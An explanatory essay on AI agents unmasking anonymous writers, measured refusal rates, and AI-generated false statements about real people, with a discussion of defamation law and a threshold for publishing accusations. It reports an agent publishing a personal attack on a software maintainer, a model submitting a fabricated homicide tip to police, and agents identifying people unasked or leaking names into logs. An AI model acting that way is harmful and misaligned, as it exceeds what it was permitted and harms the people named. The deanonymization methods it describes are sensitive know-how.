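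A recent test on real data had far lower precision. EU law requires Google to share anonymised search records with competing search engines. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the people behind these records. With the help of AI models, they compiled public details about 98,501 people, many of them conference speakers, and looked for searches that each might have made. They proposed 1,972 matches.

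Google checked the AI's proposed identifications against the names on its users' accounts. It found that 93 were right and 1,118 were wrong, and it could not settle the other 761. The researchers put precision at 5.7%, or between 4.7% and 7.7% depending on how they treated the unclear cases. Precision was 11.3% when a person reviewed the proposals first and 5.2% without review.

The task was much harder than identifying a Hacker News user because the data split each person's searches into groups of at most three, so the 5.7% figure can't be applied to accounts with hundreds of posts. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study but had no part in designing it. Still, this is a rare case in which someone knew the true identities of people who had never volunteered them, and most of the proposed names were wrong.

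### Public facts and the cost of combining them

In Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold a man's compiled criminal record from journalists, even though they wanted only entries that were already on public record somewhere. The court held that a person has a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of facts that someone could otherwise find only by searching courthouses and police stations across the country.

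Lermen and colleagues argue that this kind of obscurity no longer protects people who write under pseudonyms. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The facts that would identify these people are already public.
2. The cost of finding and combining the facts is what protected them.
3. AI agents remove that cost.
4. Therefore more people are exposed, even if nobody publishes anything new.

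The connection between the separate facts is usually not public, even though the facts themselves often are. In the road-contract case, the council's website may list the junior clerk who writes the anonymous blog, and the blog may mention her hobby and her commute. The agent's report would be the first document to identify her as the blog's author.

Linking a name to an anonymous search history can also make harmless records intimate, because it reveals who searched about illness, debt or divorce. In 2006, the internet company AOL released the search histories of about 650,000 users with their names replaced by pseudonyms. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 40 of these histories, chosen because they contained repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. In 10 cases, the agent named a person and the researchers found independent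 evidence to support the identification.

Identifying facts are also more likely to be public for the people in these tests than for most anonymous writers. The Hacker News users had made their names public, and the people behind Wen and Li's interviews had invited strangers to question them. Neither group had much reason to leave out recognisable details. Someone who is hiding would probably write more carefully, and their open and secret accounts would probably resemble each other less than the two halves of one Reddit history do. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high.

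Some models may also have used their training data to identify the people. Three of the models Wen and Li tested could name 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching. On the other hand, agents have improved since February 2026, so the figures are not an upper limit on what current agents can do.

The cost of an investigation used to protect most people, but not those with determined and well-funded enemies. Lermen and colleagues point out that their models use the same clues as a skilled investigator. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) concluded that little changes for people who already had to hide from professionals, and that the newly exposed are people nobody would have paid to find. This seems mostly right, but some of the newly exposed may also have determined enemies, such as a stalker who could not afford a private investigator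 but has a few dollars to spend on a model.

Agents can suggest a name for an anonymous account cheaply, but verifying the name still adds to the cost. At $1 to $4 per account, running an agent on the 10,000 accounts in the example would cost $10,000 to $40,000. That is only $15 to $60 per correct name, but the 670 correct names would be mixed with 740 wrong ones, and someone would have to check all 1,410.

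Checking by hand does not guarantee a correct identification either. When the UK's Office for National Statistics tested its census tables, staff claimed 81 times to have recognised someone, mostly friends and relatives, and only 40 of those claims were correct.

The falling cost also has legal consequences in Europe. Under EU guidance, whether data count as anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify people, taking into account the time and money required. D'Entremont and colleagues report that the work on Google's search data took about three hours, or €105, per confirmed match, too little, in their view, to deter anyone. They still judged the risk insignificant because they had identified only 0.094% of the people they targeted, below the 0.47% limit they had set in advance. That limit depends on assumptions about how many teams would attack the data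 and how well contracts and audits would restrain them. Even if those assumptions are right today, the same data could legally stop being anonymous once better agents identify more people.

The conclusion that exposure grows therefore seems sound, although the tests probably overstate how many ordinary users an agent can find. That conclusion also leaves out people agents name by mistake. In some of Wen and Li's tests, the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave another answer. In 81.6% of those cases, the answer was a specific wrong person. Someone wrongly named as an anonymous blog's author may find it very hard to prove that she didn't write it.

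### Sources, fraud and whistleblowers

Some people have good reasons to identify an anonymous writer. A reporter who receives a tip from someone who claims to be a council engineer needs to know whether the claim is true. Reporters at The New York Times have used their agent to look for the author of an anonymous document in the Epstein files. A fraud investigator may want to know whether one person runs ten accounts that all recommend the same fake investment. Another reader of Schneier on Security hoped the technology would expose bots, and teenagers who abuse other teenagers online.

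A false lead need not do much damage in such cases, because the investigator can usually check it. The reporter can ask her source for a staff card, and the police can ask a court to order the website to hand over an account's records. A third reader made a similar point in reply to the second, saying that a likely match isn't enough to convict anyone but might one day be enough for a judge to allow a search.

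Before publishing data, organisations can also test whether agents can identify the people in it. Lermen and colleagues suggest testing datasets this way because nobody can withdraw a dataset once others have copied it. If Anthropic had done this before releasing the interviews, it would probably have found some of the matches that Li reported a day later.

The same capability threatens people whose safety or livelihood depends on not being found. For example, a council that wants to know who writes an anonymous blog about a road contract already has a list of everyone who could have seen the documents. Its search is easier than one across a whole website because there are few candidates and the writer is almost certainly among them. The council can also pass over a suspected clerk for promotion without proof, and if it suspects the wrong clerk, she may never learn why her career stalled.

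A journalist's confidential source runs the same risk, since the source's employer can compare the published quotations with what each employee has written elsewhere. A woman who has moved away from a violent former partner and posts in a support group under a new name may be in even more danger, because he knows her history well enough to recognise details that mean nothing to others. If an agent gives him an address, he can check it by going there.

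In most of these examples, the people with good reasons already had another way to get the answer, such as asking the source or going to court. The council and the former partner mostly did not. Easier deanonymization therefore seems likely to help people with bad intentions more than those with good ones. Exceptions include the target of an anonymous harassment campaign whom the police won't help. She may gain a great deal from a correct name, but she is less able than the police to check it.

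### How often models refuse

AI companies can train their models to refuse such requests. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused to profile 30 consenting researchers. Without web search, refusal rates ranged from 0% for DeepSeek V3 to 97% for Qwen3 Coder. With web search in an ordinary chat, none of the models or products refused any requests. Among five deep research products, Google's refused every request and the other four refused none.

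These figures may not apply to current models, since most of the models tested date from 2025. The requests also gave the person's name and workplace, so the figures measure willingness to profile a named person, not to unmask an anonymous one. A model might reasonably treat a question about an academic's career as more innocent than one about who writes an anonymous blog.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) tested the free version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 with 55 plainly worded surveillance requests, including some to profile individuals and identify the owners of anonymous accounts. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 (60%). Hussain and Vincent made each request only once and chose the set to cover many kinds of surveillance, so the 60% does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with such requests in general. But both studies show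 that refusals provide incomplete protection.

A company that builds a product on a model can also instruct the model not to identify anyone. Wen and Li tested such an instruction on 143 of their invented interviews, all with people whom at least one configuration had already identified. Average success fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. Two of the 12 configurations no longer gave any correct names, but a few hardly changed.

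In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had still appeared in its search results. It would then be in the agent's logs, where an employee or a hacker could find it. An evaluator who read only the final answers would miss these cases.

An agent can also identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents ordinary analysis tasks involving two sets of records, one with names and one without. An agent running on Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A privacy instruction reduced such links but also made the agents worse at the task. A reporter who asks an agent to check leaked messages against a staff list for contradictions might therefore end up with her source's name in a file her colleagues can read.

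Publishers can't rely on removing names either. When Wen and Li used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations in the 143 interviews, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the interviewees. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of years. Replacing such details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average identification rate from 75.1% to 34.2%, but it also put false statements into the interviews. Some models labelled the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

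## False statements about real people: incidents and the law

The researchers who tested agents on dossiers and anonymous accounts mostly did not release the wrong answers. In two incidents in 2026, false statements did reach other people. An agent apparently published an attack on a named software developer, which led a news outlet to print invented quotations attributed to him. Another agent sent the police a made-up tip about a murder.

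### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, as a volunteer. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun, which presented itself as an AI agent, proposed a change to the library's code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a person to take part in any new contribution and show that they understand it. The account then published a long post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the agent had gone through his code contributions and searched the web for personal information to use against him.

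The post was a small open-ended investigation that started from Shambaugh's actual record on the project and drew a conclusion about why he had acted as he did. It said that he felt threatened by AI, was insecure and wanted to protect his "little fiefdom", which no document could confirm or refute. Shambaugh says that the post also presented "hallucinated details" as truth, but the passages he quotes are mostly guesses about his motives. They also blame him personally for deciding that AI agents were unwelcome, a claim that can be checked against the project's rules. He was applying a policy that the maintainers had already adopted.

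The clearest falsehoods came from a news outlet. On 13 February, Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations that it attributed to Shambaugh's blog but that he had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives an example, a remark that the boundary between human intent and machine output will become harder to trace. Techdirt reports that Shambaugh said Ars Technica had not contacted him. Two days after publication, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this a serious failure of the outlet's standards. Ars Technica later dismissed the reporter, according to a Futurism article quoted by Daring Fireball.

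The attack could do Shambaugh more harm than the news article, even though the article contains more provably false statements. He could lose a job over the attack's claims about his motives even if nobody can prove them false, whereas the invented remark in 404 Media's example is sensible and would hardly hurt anyone's reputation. The invented quotations were also much easier to catch, because anyone could have searched the blog for them.

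### The operator's account

The person who ran MJ Rathbun came forward anonymously about a week later. Shambaugh reproduces their statement in a follow-up post on The Shamblog, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator describes the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, manage its own reminders and blog frequently about its work. When it reported comments from other people, they usually told it to answer without consulting the operator. They say they neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication, and that they reacted to the criticism only by telling the agent to act more professionally. According to The Decoder, they also apologised to Shambaugh. They kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

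The operator almost certainly left out the word "not" in one clause of the statement, which reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" and stands between two denials. Taken literally, the clause is a confession, so a research agent could quote it exactly, cite the right page and still make a false, damaging claim about the operator.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. His evidence that the agent acted without direction includes 59 hours of continuous activity and two posts of about 1,000 words each in quick succession. The file that defined the agent's personality also contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". But the operator supplied that file and remains anonymous, and nobody has published full logs. 404 Media likewise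 could not establish from the public evidence whether an agent had acted alone.

Shambaugh also worries that other AI systems will read the post. If an employer asks a chatbot to assess his job application, the chatbot may find the accusation and repeat it. This fear is reasonable, because the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested readily accepted false documents. However, a careful agent can now compare the accusation with Shambaugh's own account.

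### The tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

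The model wrote that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page did not describe the perpetrator. The model named nobody in the tip. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

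The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story carried by the radio station WADK, reports that officials did not explain why. If the filter reacted to the empty fields, a false tip with a name and phone number might have got through.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them about it on 7 October, while Anthropic says 8 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after they were told. The spam filter had kept it from detectives, but nobody had realised that an AI had made it up.

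In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic groups the case with other sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, and judges that the incidents described had "minimal real-world impact". The company thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The police department objected to an AI presenting fabricated information as if it came from a person with knowledge of a killing. Both points can be true, because a detective who read the tip would have been misled whatever the model was trying to do.

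The incident shows the danger of letting an agent send what it writes. If the model had also made up a description, detectives might have searched for a real person who matched it. The incident is not evidence of how often research agents invent witnesses, because the model was not investigating the murder.

### What makes a statement defamatory

Defamation law allows people to sue over false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, the person suing generally has to establish four things:

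1. *A false statement of fact about them.* "She asked an official to rewrite the specification" is a statement of fact, while "she is a disgrace to the council" is an opinion.
2. *Publication.* Somebody other than the person described must have received the statement. One reader is enough.
3. *Fault.* A private person usually has to show at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to show *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later rulings extended this to other public figures.
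4. *Harm.* This may be lost income or damage to reputation. For some serious accusations, such as a crime, courts may presume it.

The Philadelphia tip fails the first test because it was not about a particular person. The attack on Shambaugh is harder to classify. Its guesses about insecurity are probably opinion, but the US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that the words "I think" do not protect a statement that implies false facts. Invented quotations can also be defamatory if they make the supposed speaker look bad, but the quotation in 404 Media's example does not.

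English law is less favourable to publishers. The person suing must show that the statement caused serious harm or is likely to, but the publisher must then prove it was true or rely on another defence. The Defamation Act 2013 provides one for statements on a matter of public interest, if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing them served that interest. A newspaper can win with this defence even if its story is false. Courts consider the newspaper's conduct, including whether it checked the story and gave the subject a chance to reply, as newsroom codes require.

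The burden of proof matters most when nobody can find out the truth. Suppose a newspaper reports that a councillor spoke to an official in a car park, and no evidence ever settles whether she did. If she sued in America, she would normally lose because she couldn't prove the report false. In England, the newspaper would have to prove the report true, so its defence of truth would fail and the outcome would depend on how carefully it had worked.

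### How courts have treated AI output

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it made up an accusation that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The journalist soon established that the accusation was false and did not publish it. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its limits and the journalist had the real complaint. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages.

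This is one decision by a state trial court, and its first ground may not apply to research agents. A company that sells reports with citations invites customers to treat them as factual, so a general warning that AI makes mistakes seems a weaker defence for such a product. No court had to decide that question in Walters' case.

In *Battle v. Microsoft*, an aerospace educator complained that Bing's AI search had merged him with a man of almost the same name who had a terrorism-related conviction. This is the same error as attributing one Peter Lowe's criminal record to another Peter Lowe, the councillor's brother. A federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024, so there was no public ruling on whether Microsoft was liable.

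The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its AI had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He said he had alerted the company months earlier and that the false statements had continued. Such a warning makes fault easier to argue because the company can no longer claim it didn't know. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court tested the argument. In October 2025, Starbuck sued Google over other false statements, including accusations of sexual assault, and Google asked the court to dismiss the case.

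Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges in a 2025 lawsuit that an AI summary above Google's search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says that the linked pages did not support this statement and that customers cancelled contracts because of it. If the company can prove that the summary caused the cancellations, it will have the evidence of damage that Walters lacked. It may also need to show only negligence, because it is probably not a public figure.

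A complaint in Norway relies on data protection law instead. A man with no criminal record asked ChatGPT about himself, and it answered that he had murdered two of his children. It correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy organisation noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the EU rule that personal data must be accurate. Such a complaint does not need proof of lost income or of a wide audience. noyb also argued that a disclaimer does not make inaccurate data lawful. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT before the complaint, and it no longer gave that answer, but noyb said the false information might still be in the model.

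The regional court in Hamburg, Germany, went further than the court in Georgia. In September 2025, it issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement. The two rulings do not directly conflict, because an order to stop repeating a falsehood is easier to obtain than damages.

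By the end of 2025, no American jury had decided whether an AI company must pay damages for a defamatory output. Later rulings may have changed that.

### Developer, operator and publisher

A model can't be sued, so courts look for a person or company behind the statement. The *developer* trained the model, the *operator* set the agent up and gave it access to tools, and the *publisher* put the statement before an audience. In Philadelphia, Anthropic was both developer and operator. MJ Rathbun's operator had switched between models from several providers, so it might be hard even to establish which company's model wrote the attack.

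The operator seems the most natural defendant in that case. They gave the agent a public blog, told it to post often and did not read what it wrote. If their account is true, they did not know about the attack, which would make actual malice hard to prove. Negligence would be easier to prove, because anyone who lets software publish about real people without review can expect it to make a mistake eventually. But Shambaugh would first have to identify the operator.

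Developers have better defences when they neither chose the topic nor published the result. A US law, Section 230, also broadly protects websites from liability for what other people post. Courts have not settled whether it covers text that a company's own model writes, and OpenAI did not rely on it against Walters.

Someone who repeats a false accusation can be liable for it. A newspaper that copies an agent's claim about the councillor can't avoid liability by naming the agent as its source. Ars Technica took responsibility for publishing quotations that a tool had invented. In most investigations, the person who decides to act on a report therefore has the strongest reason to check it.

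### A threshold for publishing

That person needs to know how sure is sure enough. Suppose publishing a true accusation has a benefit *B*, which includes stopping the wrongdoing, and publishing a false one has a cost *C*. Publishing nothing counts as zero. If the accusation is true with probability *p*, the expected value of publishing it is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is positive only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

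The required probability rises with the cost of a mistake:

| Cost of a false report, compared with the benefit of a true one | Required probability |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 80% |
| 19 times as large | 95% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

Suppose the editor of the local newspaper thinks that falsely accusing the councillor would do 19 times as much harm as a true story would do good. After reading an agent's report and its sources, she puts the chance that the councillor steered the contract at 80%. If *B* is the good a true story would do, publishing has an expected value of 0.8*B* − 0.2 × 19*B*, or −3*B*, so she should hold the story.

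She can also work out how much more evidence she needs. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so to get from 80% to 95% she needs evidence at least 4.75 times as likely to turn up if the accusation is true as if it is false. An official's email complaining that the councillor had made him change the specification might be ten times as likely if the accusation is true, which would raise the odds to 40 to 1, or about 98%. Another website's copy of the original newspaper story would barely change the odds.

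Even if she is 98% sure the accusation is true, she should not necessarily publish at once. Publishing immediately would have an expected value of about 0.51*B*. If one phone call could settle the matter, she would publish only if the accusation was true, which raises the expected value to about 0.98*B*. The call is worth making unless it would lose her nearly half the story's value. The threshold is a minimum for acting when no easy check remains.

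Different claims in the same report need different thresholds. The newspaper could publish sooner that the council gave the contract to a firm in which her brother once held shares, because that claim is on record and does less damage. The editor would still have to consider what the article implies, since readers may take a series of true facts about a family as an accusation of corruption. An agent that hands a lead to a reporter needs a much lower threshold than a newspaper, because a false lead does little harm if the reporter checks it. An agent that could send the same lead straight to the police would need a far higher threshold.

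### Objections to weighing benefit against harm

*B* and *C* have no common unit. Nobody can say exactly how many pounds of recovered public money equal a councillor's career, so an editor who wants to publish can choose numbers that let her. But she often doesn't need exact numbers. If she is confident only that the harm of a false accusation is between 9 and 99 times the benefit of a true one, the threshold is between 90% and 99%. A claim that is 80% likely to be true is below the threshold anywhere in that range, and a claim at 99.5% is above it. Colleagues can also use the formula to question her decisions. If she publishes at 80%, she is acting as if a false accusation is at most four times as bad as a true one is good, and they can ask whether she believes that.

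A deeper objection is that people may have a right not to be falsely accused, which a benefit to others can't outweigh. If a newspaper publishes 100 unrelated accusations, each with a 96% chance of being true, it should expect to harm about four innocent people. Weighing total benefit against total harm justifies publication because the public gains enough from the other 96 accusations, but none of that gain goes to the four people falsely accused.

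This objection seems right if the formula is the whole rule. A very large *B* would justify publishing on weak evidence, and an editor could use it to excuse careless work on an important story. It is better to require certain steps first, whatever the benefit, such as reading the original documents and asking the accused for a response. The threshold then applies only to claims that have passed those steps. Some risk to innocent people remains, but a rule that allowed none would stop nearly all reporting on wrongdoing.

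The formula also covers findings that are correct but intrusive. When an agent uncovers a private person's affair, publishing the truth may do more harm than good, in which case *B* is negative. No probability is then high enough to justify publishing, since greater certainty only makes the harm more likely. Because the statement is true, the person would have to rely on privacy or data protection law rather than defamation law.

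### Counting damaging errors separately

An editor can't tell from average accuracy alone whether an agent's accusations meet her threshold. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 of an agent's claims. 950 are harmless claims about details such as dates and job titles, and 931 of those are correct. The other 50 are damaging claims about identifiable people, and only 30 of those are correct. The agent's overall precision is 96.1%, which is above a 95% threshold, but its precision on accusations is 60%. The 3% rate of false claims in the volunteers' dossiers is also an average over harmless and damaging claims.

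Other tests already account for severity. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as measuring both how severe a harm would be and whether a model's response makes it more likely. For research agents, an evaluator could mark every damaging claim about an identifiable person before checking any of them. The evaluator should then report how many such claims there were, how many were true, false or impossible to settle, and, separately, how many were true but intrusive.

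Evaluations should also report recall, abstention and calibration separately for damaging claims. For example, when an agent states 95% confidence, it may be right 95% of the time about dates but much less often about crimes.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of an agent's damaging claims are false, an evaluator must check a random sample of at least 59 claims and find no errors. Showing that fewer than 1% are false takes at least 299. These numbers assume that errors are independent, so the claims should concern many different people. The evaluator would also need some evidence of whether each accusation is true that did not come from the agent.

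The results should also include what the agent did with each claim. A false accusation would count as the same error in a table of precision whether it was in a draft, a public post or a message to the police, but a reporter can still delete the draft.
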